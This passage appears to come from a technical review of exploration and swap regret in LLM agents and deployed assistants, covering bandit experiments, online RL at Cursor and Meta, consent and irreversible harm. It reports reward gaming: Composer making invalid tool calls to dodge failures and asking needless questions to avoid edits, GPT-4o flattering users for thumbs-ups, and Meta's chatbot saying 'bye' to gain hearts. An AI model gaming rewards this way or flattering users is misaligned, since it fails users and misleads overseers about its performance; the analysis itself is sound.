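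They also found that summarizing past results can hurt performance. In one sequence, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did better than any fixed action when given the full history, but much worse than standard algorithms when given only each action's total loss. A table of averages leaves out nothing useful in the five-button problem, because the order of the results doesn't matter there. When payoffs change, the order may be the most useful information in the history.

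### What average reward can hide

Krishnamurthy and colleagues couldn't detect most failures from rewards alone. Detecting a gap of 0.2 takes about 1/0.2² = 25 trials of each button, or 125 for all five, but a run has only 100 rounds. Even a good algorithm is therefore still exploring when the run ends. Random play earns 44 points on average, and chance typically moves a run's total by about 5 points, so the small gain from exploring well is hard to see in 10 or 20 runs.

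Researchers have counted suffix failures to detect too little exploration. A run has a suffix failure at round $t$ if the agent never chooses the best action from that round on. Another measure is greedy frequency, the share of rounds in which the agent picks the action with the highest average reward so far. Neither measure is enough alone, because an agent that always plays at random almost never has a suffix failure, and a good algorithm also makes mostly greedy choices once it has found the best action.

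In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these measures to study training. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on random five-action problems of 50 rounds, then tested it on 64 runs of 300 rounds. One version learned from worked examples of UCB's calculations. Two others used reinforcement learning, one with the rewards in the game and the other with a reward for agreeing with UCB.

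| Agent | Average reward | Best action chosen | Greedy frequency | Suffix failures at round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 4.7% |
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Qwen, worked examples | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, game rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, agreement with UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9.4% |

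The greedy rule earned slightly more reward than Thompson sampling, although it stopped choosing the best action in a quarter of its runs. In the other runs it found the best action early and lost no reward to further exploration, which made up for the failures. A suffix failure also reduces reward only slightly if the agent has settled on an action that is nearly as good.

Training raised Qwen's average reward by about a third, but it also introduced suffix failures. They occurred in 6 of 64 runs (the 9.4% in the last row), compared with none before training, and that increase is unlikely to be chance. UCB had three failures, and the difference between three and six could easily be chance.

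The model's written reasoning shows how it came to abandon actions. UCB's bonus for an action it has tried $n$ times by round $t$ is $C\sqrt{\log t/n}$. This bonus grows while the action goes unused, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model that learned to agree with UCB usually wrote $C\sqrt{\log(n+1)/n}$ instead, which doesn't grow with $t$. With $C=0.5$, UCB's bonus for an action tried once is 1.07 at round 100 and 1.19 at round 300, while the model's version stays at 0.42 however many rounds pass. If the one trial went badly, the model may never try the action again.

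The training reward did little to correct this lack of exploration. UCB made the greedy choice in 83% of the first 50 rounds, so a model rewarded for agreeing with UCB can collect most of the reward by being greedy. Chen and colleagues argue that UCB's few exploratory choices give the model too weak a signal to learn from.

### Do newer models still commit too early?

In 2024, language models struggled to learn from their own outcomes partly because they were bad at arithmetic. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished record of rewards from five actions and asked which action had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the record was long and the averages were close, while GPT-5-mini was right every time.

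Better arithmetic doesn't seem to stop models from committing early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model had to delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the prompt included each peer's record so far. Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, even when it was the worse one. UCB mostly chose the better peer.

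By the same rule as before, detecting a gap of 0.1 takes about 100 trials of each peer, so no agent could have been sure of the answer after 50 questions. The models erred by stopping their tests after only a few questions. This loses at most 5 correct answers on average in a run of 50 questions, but the loss keeps growing with more questions if the model never reconsiders.

The names of the actions can also lead models to commit to one before they have any evidence. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three actions worth 75, 50 and 25 points. They scaled regret so that always choosing the best action scores 0, always choosing the worst scores 1, and random play scores 0.5. In one condition the rewards had no noise, so trying each action once would have revealed the best one.

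| Action names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| "Highest", "Intermediate", "Lowest", correctly assigned | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| The same names, with highest and lowest exchanged | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

UCB, which does not use the actions' names, scored 0.15. With misleading names, Qwen and OLMo did worse than random play because they kept choosing the action called "Highest". OLMo's regret reached 1.00 in the clothing recommendation task. Most of the misleading names had little effect on Gemini, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the clothing task when the names drew on real-world knowledge.

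The models also explored much more when the payoffs were negative, even though subtracting 100 from every payoff doesn't change which action is best or by how much. They seem to have treated any positive reward as evidence of a good choice.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested more recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, without tools or any memory beyond the history in the prompt. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to search 160,000 four-letter codes, most of them unusable, and then had to name the best code it could. It could use each measurement to test a new code or re-test an old one. The paper compared the models with a simple rule that re-tests its best code a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries codes one letter away from it. The highest possible score is 8.76.

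| Agent | Re-tests, artificial problem | Score | Re-tests, real protein data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

All five models did slightly worse than the simple rule on the artificial problem, but Karim and Keon tuned the rule after the runs. The differences were much larger on the protein data, where DeepSeek tried an average of only 2.4 different codes in 60 measurements.

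Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek used between half and nearly all of their measurements on re-tests even when every reading was exact, so noise doesn't explain the re-testing. A table of past readings barely helped, but a list of untried codes reduced re-testing in all three, which suggests that they could no longer come up with new codes to try. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, often choosing a winner based on a single lucky reading.

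This experiment scores only the final choice, so it doesn't measure regret. A bad trial uses up a measurement but carries no other penalty, which ought to make exploration more attractive than in an ordinary bandit problem.

Harris and Slivkins found that models are good at one kind of exploration, which is suggesting a short list of good candidates when there are too many possible actions to try, such as every title that might suit a given abstract. An ordinary bandit algorithm can then choose among the candidates.

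### Adding exploration from outside

A simple way to make a model less repetitive is to raise its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in 20 runs of 500 rounds, on a problem where the best action paid 0.2 more than the others on average:

| Method | Regret | Suffix failures at halfway |
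|---|---|---|
| UCB | 17.6 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| DORA | 28.7 | 0% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 48.5 | 47% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% |
| Temperature 0 or 0.7 | 90.0 | 90% |

At the two lowest temperatures, the model chose the best action in 10% of rounds, as it would if it had picked one action at the start of each run, kept to it, and been right in 2 of 20 runs. A temperature of 1.5 ended the suffix failures, but it also led to more invalid answers and kept the model from settling on the best action.

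DORA, the method that Gurjar and colleagues propose, prompts the model for several candidate actions and scores each by the probability the model assigns to its wording. It then picks one at random, giving all candidates equal chances at the start of a run and increasingly favouring high scores as the run goes on. This fixed schedule suits payoffs that stay the same, but the agent could miss an action that improves late in the run, when it explores less.

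Choi and colleagues also took the decision away from the model. Their method, MACE, uses a version of UCB to choose which peer to consult, based on features such as how much the peers' answers differ. When they gave the models the same features and asked them to balance exploration and exploitation, the results were often worse than when peers were chosen at random. Their proof that MACE's regret is of order $\sqrt T\log T$ assumes that expected rewards are a linear function of the features.

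### Showing the agent its regret

Another remedy is to give agents information that bandit feedback leaves out. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. One version of the game had three routes, the third of which was always at least as good as the others. Some agents saw the payoff of the route they had taken, as in bandit feedback, while others saw their regret, meaning how much higher their payoff would have been on the best route in that round.

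The table gives the average number of agents on the best route when they saw only their own results:

| History in the prompt | Payoffs shown | Regrets shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 8.3 | 17.5 |
| Summary | 15.9 | 17.7 |

For comparison, Exp3 averaged 13.8 and human players 14.8. An agent given a regret of zero can infer that no other route would have been better, which it could otherwise learn only by trying the other routes. But calculating regret requires the reward for every route, which only the simulator has. In most real bandit problems, nobody could tell the agent its regret.

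Less regret didn't make the agents better off. If all 18 take the third route, each has a cost of 360, compared with 300 when that route doesn't exist and they split evenly between the other two.

### How much of this measures swap regret?

None of these experiments reports a language model's swap regret, but in some cases we can infer it. If each action's average payoff stays the same over time, the best replacement for any action is the action with the highest average payoff. Expected swap regret then equals expected external regret, provided the replacement rule is fixed in advance. The regret figures for DORA and for misleading names are therefore also swap-regret figures.

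In the two-action tests by Park and colleagues, swap regret is at most twice the external regret when external regret is positive, and zero when it is negative. Goodyear and colleagues compared each choice with the best route in the same round, a standard at least as strict as swap regret. With summarised histories, they found regret near zero in the three-route game.

In all these cases, a model with low external regret also has low swap regret, so we can't tell from these tests whether it could have one without the other. Testing that would require at least three actions and changing payoffs, so that no single substitute is best for every action, as in the ten-round example at the start. Nobody seems to have tested language models on such problems under bandit feedback.

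Low external regret in an experiment means the model did about as well as it would have by always playing the best single action in the environments tested. This doesn't guarantee low regret in other environments, and renaming the actions alone ruined some models' results. In games with more than two actions, low external regret also doesn't rule out the kind of steering described earlier.

### Training on swap regret

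Park and colleagues proposed training models to reduce regret directly. The method generates many sequences of losses, has the model choose actions on each, and adjusts the model's weights to lower its external regret, so it doesn't need labels for the right actions. Small models trained this way had regret that grew more slowly than the number of rounds on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed.

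*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) extended the idea to swap regret. The training loss is the average squared swap regret. The model has a single layer of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine earlier parts of their input. This layer has a separate unit, called a head, for each action. Each head outputs a distribution over actions, and the model plays the stationary distribution of the matrix that these distributions form, as in Blum and Mansour's algorithm.

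They proved that weights which make each head act as one of Blum and Mansour's learners are a stationary point of this training loss, where its slope is zero. This doesn't prove that training will reach those weights, or that no others are better. The design also includes the stationary-distribution step, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

Park and Ozdaglar also trained the model from random weights and had copies play a version of rock-paper-scissors for 20 rounds. The most a player could have gained by replacing one action with another was 0.063 per round, compared with 0.062 for Blum and Mansour's algorithm and 0.111 for uniform play. Replacing all the actions at once would have gained 0.096. To get these results, they had to multiply the trained weights by the number of actions. Without that correction, the gains were 0.097 for replacing one action and 0.163 for replacing all of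 them.

The model is very different from a language model. It takes losses as numbers and is given the loss of every action after each round. The theorem also assumes that training losses are normally distributed. Park and Ozdaglar leave bandit feedback and large language models to future work. A bandit version seems possible, since a simulator can calculate swap regret even if the model is given only the losses of the actions it chose, but the model would also have to learn to explore.

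## What does exploration cost in a deployed assistant, and who pays?

An AI assistant usually gives one answer to a question. The company may see how the person reacts to it, but not how they would have reacted to a different one, so a deployed assistant has bandit feedback at best. Often it has less, because most people don't react at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. For most of the others, the company has to guess the payoff, as in partial monitoring.

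Within a conversation, an assistant can try one approach and switch to another if it fails. The user who sat through the failed attempt then also benefits from what it revealed. The experiments in the previous section tested this kind of exploration. A company can also give randomly chosen users different versions of its assistant and compare the results (an A/B test), or retrain the model on live use to make answers that went well more likely. In both cases, what the company learns from an answer given to one user mostly benefits other users.

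When reactions are rare, A/B tests need many users. Han and colleagues gave each of three versions at least a million prompts. Per million messages, the baseline got about 1,000 heart reactions, a second version 1,097 and a third 1,280. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 46, so a gain of 97 is only just detectable, even with a million prompts per version.

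### Learning from accepted and rejected code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains two AI features on live use. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified account of its training, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

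$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so Tab should show it only if $p$ is above 25%.

This resembles the earlier problem with one known action and one untried one. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor doesn't learn whether the programmer would have accepted the suggestion. Showing a suggestion that programmers accept 15% of the time loses an average of only 0.1 per trial and takes a moment of the programmer's attention.

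Tab explores because the model chooses its output at random. Cursor then uses a policy gradient, a method that estimates how small changes to the model's weights θ would change the average score $R$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R]=\mathbb E\bigl[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\bigr]=\mathbb E\left[R\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of output $a$ when the code is in state $s$. As in importance weighting, the formula divides by the probability of the chosen output. The formula holds only for data from the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next adjustment. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues wrote.

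The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that programmers would reject.

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that writes and edits code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, checks the new version on benchmarks and releases it. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

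Composer also learned two unwanted habits from its rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples with an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

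In both cases, Composer could avoid a bad score by not doing the task. Tab can also avoid a bad score by showing nothing, but that is intentional, since a programmer who hasn't asked for a suggestion loses little without one. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a needless question does lose something, which Composer's reward didn't count. Swap regret only counts losses in the reward it is calculated from, so it would not have revealed the problem. Replacing the questions with risky edits would have lowered Composer's score.

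Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This is plausible for code, where failures are often visible, but less convincing when users like an answer that isn't good for them.

### When users prefer the worse answer

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

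OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other tests generally looked good too, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

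A larger A/B test with the same measurements probably wouldn't have helped. If flattering answers get a thumbs-up 60% of the time and candid ones 50%, more trials would only make a bandit algorithm choose flattery more consistently, and its average swap regret in thumbs-ups would approach zero. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it is harder to learn from because it takes longer to observe and depends on many answers.

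Han and colleagues measured a similar trade-off at Meta. They trained one model to predict which messages would get a heart, then used its predictions as part of the reward for the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. The table shows what happened as they gave hearts more weight:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live use | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
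| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, the version with the highest weight kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a warm tone may be easiest to mistake for help.

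### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose an assistant holds ten million conversations a day, each with a different person, and gives an experimental answer in 0.1% of them, or 10,000 a day. If each experimental answer has a 1% chance of harming the user, they harm 100 people a day on average, or 36,500 a year.

The net harm from exploration is the harm the trials do minus the harm the usual answer would have done to the same people. If the usual answer harms 0.1% of users, it would have harmed 10 of these 10,000 people, so the trials harm 90 more. If it harms 2%, it would have harmed 200, so the trials spare 100 people a day. In that case, the assistant's usual answers are a much bigger problem than its trials, since they harm about 200,000 people a day.

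How long a harmful trial lasts depends on how much of the harm the company can see. If the company learned of every case, it would notice on the first day that 100 users had been harmed instead of the expected 10, and it could stop the trial. If users reported harm as rarely as Meta's users give hearts, the company would receive one report from the trials every ten days on average, and in ten days the trials would harm about 1,000 people.

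Exploration can harm many people even when regret per round is low. If the assistant chooses among ten styles of answer in ten million conversations a day, the recommended rate of uniform play for Exp3 over a year is only 0.006%, but that leads to about 220,000 random choices. If each has a 1% chance of harming someone, they would harm about 2,200 people. The number of random choices grows with the square root of the number of conversations, so a hundred times as many conversations leads to ten times as many random choices. Average regret can therefore tend to zero while the number of people harmed keeps rising, and if the harm is irreversible, nothing the assistant learns will make up for it.

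### Who bears the cost

In the standard bandit problem, the same agent bears any loss from exploration and later benefits from it, but with an assistant, the user who gets the trial answer bears the loss and later users benefit. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, therefore describe exploration as an externality that future users impose on the current one. Without future users, the assistant would have no reason to give any answer except the one that looks best now.

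A greedy assistant, which always gives the answer that currently looks best, avoids the externality but may never discover a better answer. Raghavan and colleagues show that differences among users can sometimes provide enough exploration. In their model, the expected reward is a linear function of features of the user and the action, and these features vary slightly at random. Serving one user well therefore also reveals something about other users and actions. A greedy algorithm that updates in batches then has nearly the lowest possible average regret, which over $T$ users is at most of order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is about 100 for a million users, compared with 1,000 for a rate of $\sqrt{T}$. But the result depends on the linear model, which lets the algorithm predict how untried actions will do. An assistant that never tries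 a new kind of answer may have no way to predict how well it would do.

The losses from exploration can also fall mostly on one group of users. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) illustrates this with two groups that share one uncertain option and each have a better option of their own. Suppose the shared option has an average reward of 0.4, group A's own option is known to average 0.5, and group B's is known to average 0.65. By the earlier rule of about 1/Δ² trials for a gap of Δ, group A alone would need 100 trials to reject the shared option and would lose a total reward of 10, while group B alone would need 16 trials and lose 4.

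If the groups pool their results, 100 trials are enough for both. The total loss is lowest if group A runs them all, because each trial loses 0.1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Group A then loses 10, the same as it would alone, and group B loses nothing. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions, every algorithm that minimises total regret in the long run leaves some group with no benefit from sharing. A standard version of UCB is one of these algorithms.

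Baek and Farias propose choosing the division that maximises the product of the groups' savings compared with learning alone, a solution from John Nash's theory of bargaining. If group B makes $n$ of the 100 trials, group A saves $0.1n$ and group B saves $0.25(16-n)$. The product is largest at $n=8$, where group A loses 9.2 and group B loses 2, so the total loss rises from 10 to 11.2. In a case study with real data on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, this method spread the savings more evenly across race and age groups with only a small increase in total regret.

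Users who opt out of an assistant's experiments can still benefit from them, because they get the improved version anyway. But if everyone opts out, there is no data to learn from. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows a similar benefit for an agent that can watch another agent learn with UCB. The watching agent can keep its own regret constant, however long the run.

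### Consent and the case for experimenting

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests and rarely tell users about them. It considers the risk usually minimal when a test compares message formats, but prefers informed consent, or an explanation afterwards, for sensitive topics or manipulative methods. Conversations with assistants are often sensitive. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

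Automated exploration is harder to oversee than an ordinary A/B test, because staff choose the versions in an A/B test and can review them before any user sees them, while a bandit algorithm picks each trial itself. Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Exploring or Exploiting?* that such autonomous experiments pose risks of their own and have received too little attention. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the kind of institutional checks that medicine developed after notorious abuses.

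Medical researchers often require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better, before they assign patients at random. Uniform exploration doesn't meet this requirement once the evidence is clear, because it keeps giving some users answers that are probably worse. UCB and Thompson sampling come closer to meeting it, since they favour actions that could still be the best. But when payoffs can change, an agent also needs to retry actions that looked worse earlier, and the users who receive those answers may reasonably object.

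Not experimenting has drawbacks too. The Petrie-Flom Center (2015) gives the example of a chief executive who is considering sending employees letters about their peers to encourage them to save more. If she sends the letters to everyone and savings rise, she can't tell whether the letters were the cause. Sending them to a random half of the employees would show their effect. An assistant's default answers are like an untested letter, except that they may reach hundreds of millions of people. If the answers do harm, everyone who receives them is exposed, and the company may never find out.

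Asking for consent can interfere with the measurement, because the employees might have behaved differently if they had known beforehand why they were getting different letters. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which interested users test a version before its release. Volunteers would then be the first exposed to a bad version, but people who sign up to test a chatbot may not react as other users would.

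The evidence on whether people object to experiments is mixed. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* describes surveys in which many people would rather give everyone the worse of two policies than assign the two at random, although it notes doubts about how widely this applies. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found an error in the statistics behind a prominent study of this kind. They tested seven of the nine scenarios, and correcting the error removed the aversion in all seven. In their own research, people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. If that is right, a company can make its trials more acceptable by improving the worst answer anyone might get.

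### Learning from fewer trials

A company can reduce the cost of exploration by choosing more informative trials. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Their algorithm generates 16 answers to each prompt. For every possible pair, 100 small networks predict which answer people would prefer, and the algorithm requests a choice on the pair where the predictions vary most. For a question about a comment's tone, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is much more informative than one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

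With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched a standard method with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the model continuously instead of waiting until all the data was collected. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that with a million choices it would match the standard method with a billion, but they didn't test this. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made all the choices in place of people and also judged the results, so the saving could differ with real users.

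In the earlier example, running a tenth as many trials would reduce the number of people harmed from 100 a day to 10, if the risk per trial stayed the same. But the risk might rise, because answers the model is unsure about may be bad more often. This matters less if paid raters compare the answers, since they don't act on them.

Feedback can also be expensive. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that sends each prompt to one of several language models but can get only a limited number of answers rated. The algorithm requests ratings for the past prompts that would reduce its uncertainty most. For $T$ prompts, $K$ models, $d$ features describing each prompt and a budget of $m$ ratings, its regret bound is of order $dT\sqrt{K/m}$, up to logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the budget halves the bound.

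They simulated 60,000 prompts and six models, measuring regret against the best model for each prompt:

| Feedback budget | Rating the chosen answer, current prompt only | Rating the chosen answer, best past prompt | Rating all six answers, best past prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,790 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 3,021 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 2,091 | 1,568 | 74 |

Choosing past prompts carefully reduced regret by about a quarter at the two larger budgets. Rating all six answers to each prompt helped far more. With 1,000 prompts, this took 6,000 ratings and led to less than half the regret of 20,000 ratings of chosen answers. The system can also send every prompt to the model that looks best, because it learns about the others from answers that users needn't see. In effect, the company pays for full information on a small sample of prompts so that users don't get worse answers for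 the sake of exploration. The ratings still have to reflect what is good for users, which neither a paid rater nor another language model can guarantee.

A model that predicts users' reactions can also replace some live tests. Han and colleagues used one to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, then compared the scores with the later change in heart reactions. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could reject a version that users would like less before anyone received it. But this check would not catch a version that gets more hearts by saying goodbye too often.

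Companies already limit live exploration in other systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that they usually apply reinforcement learning to a narrow component and leave the surrounding system unchanged. Meta trains its ad-auction bidding policy cautiously on past data, because mistakes in live auctions are costly. Learning from past data still requires some variety in the logged actions and a record of how likely each one was. Even then, corrections based on those probabilities can be fragile. When YouTube loosened its cap on importance weights, which limits the influence of rarely chosen actions, one of its live measures worsened by 0.5%.

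## When is exploration unsafe, and what guarantee remains if it is restricted?

An assistant with tools can do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a payment to a fraudster. The regret bounds in earlier sections assume that each round's utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the agent can carry on after a bad round. Such harm can break both assumptions.

### A loss that no later round repairs

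Suppose an agent with three tools performs a million tasks, and deleting a customer's data is as bad as failing 100,000 of them. If we give a deletion a utility of 0, the same as a failed task, it counts toward regret as just one failure among a million tasks. If we rescale utilities so that a deletion loses 1 and a failed task loses 0.00001, Ito's bound of $N\sqrt T$ allows a regret of about 3,000, ignoring constants. That equals the loss from 3,000 deletions, whereas failing every task would lose only 10, so the bound is no use on either scale.

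The agent may also be unable to recover from a bad action, as in the earlier example where its first action decided whether it earned 0 or 1 forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Swap regret barely reflects the loss from an irreversible mistake. If the agent destroys the data in its first task and every action afterwards gives a reward of 0, its swap regret over a million rounds is at most 1, even though it may have lost nearly a million in reward.

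### Why an agent that tries everything meets disaster

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that asymptotically optimal agents, a kind of thorough learner, are bound to run into trouble. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current situation. This standard is modest in one respect, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could there.

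The proof first shows that an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying any plan. Suppose an agent tries some plan exactly ten times and then gives up on it. Another environment could look identical up to that point but give the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. The agent would give up after ten tries there too and fall short of the optimum, so it can't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any finite number of tries.

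Suppose a plan has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, and opportunities to try it keep recurring. The agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. If it keeps trying the plan, it is certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it first loses the ability to try it, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation.

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. This assumption seems safe in the real world, and Cohen and colleagues note that the existing asymptotically optimal agents they discuss try everything even without it.

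Requiring success in every computable environment is much more questionable. It forces the agent to act on the possibility that the next deletion will bring paradise, however many deletions have gone badly. An agent that weighs possibilities by their probability can stop trying. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a risky one gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on, if it ever switches. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed trial in round 100, the chance that the risky action never switches is about 99%, and another trial is worth at most 0.455. The agent then does better by no longer trying the risky action, but this means it is not asymptotically optimal.

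"Incapacitation" also covers harmless or even welcome outcomes. If a company takes away an agent's permission to delete files, deletion becomes inaccessible, which satisfies the theorem. The theorem also gives no bound on when a disaster would happen, and it could be long after the agent has been retired. The result is therefore a good argument against asymptotic optimality as a goal, but it doesn't prove that every learning agent will destroy something.

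A no-swap-regret agent with a fixed list of actions faces a milder version of the problem. In several experiments, Neu saw roughly √T trials per action, which is about 1,000 in a million rounds. If one action has a 0.1% chance of destroying data each time the agent uses it, there is a 63% chance that it destroys data at least once in 1,000 uses.

### Forbidding some actions

The simplest remedy is to remove the dangerous actions from the agent's list and run an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm on the rest. All the earlier bounds then hold with N as the number of permitted actions, but they do not bound how much better a forbidden action would have been.

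Permissions can also vary from round to round, for example if an agent may delete files only when a backup exists. Gaillard, Saha and Dan (2022), in *One Arrow, Two Kills*, study this under the name of sleeping bandits. If $S_t$ is the set of actions permitted in round $t$, the regret for not replacing $a$ with $b$ is

$$\sum_{t:\,a_t=a,\;b\in S_t}\bigl(u_t(b)-u_t(a)\bigr),$$

which covers only the rounds in which $b$ was permitted. Their algorithm, a variant of Exp3, keeps this at order $\sqrt{NT}$ for every pair of actions, up to logarithmic factors. It can cope with any sequence of payoffs and permissions fixed in advance. The result is about internal regret, but adding up the worst replacement for each action gives a swap-regret bound of order $N\sqrt{NT}$, about the same as Blum and Mansour's.

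External regret is a poor measure of performance when the set of permitted actions changes. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, B gives 0.5 and C gives 0. A and B are permitted in the first half of a million rounds, and B and C in the second. An agent that plays A and then C gets a total reward of 500,000, the same as if it had played B throughout. It has no external regret when compared with each action over the rounds in which that action was permitted, even though it played the worse of the two permitted actions for the whole second half. Its regret for not replacing C with B is 250,000.

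Even when players have no sleeping internal regret, the stronger measure, their play may not approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with changing permissions. Gaillard and colleagues saw signs of convergence in experiments with their algorithm, but *Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (2026) gives a counterexample to any general guarantee, in which one player has an action that is available only half the time.

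### Staying close to a trusted baseline

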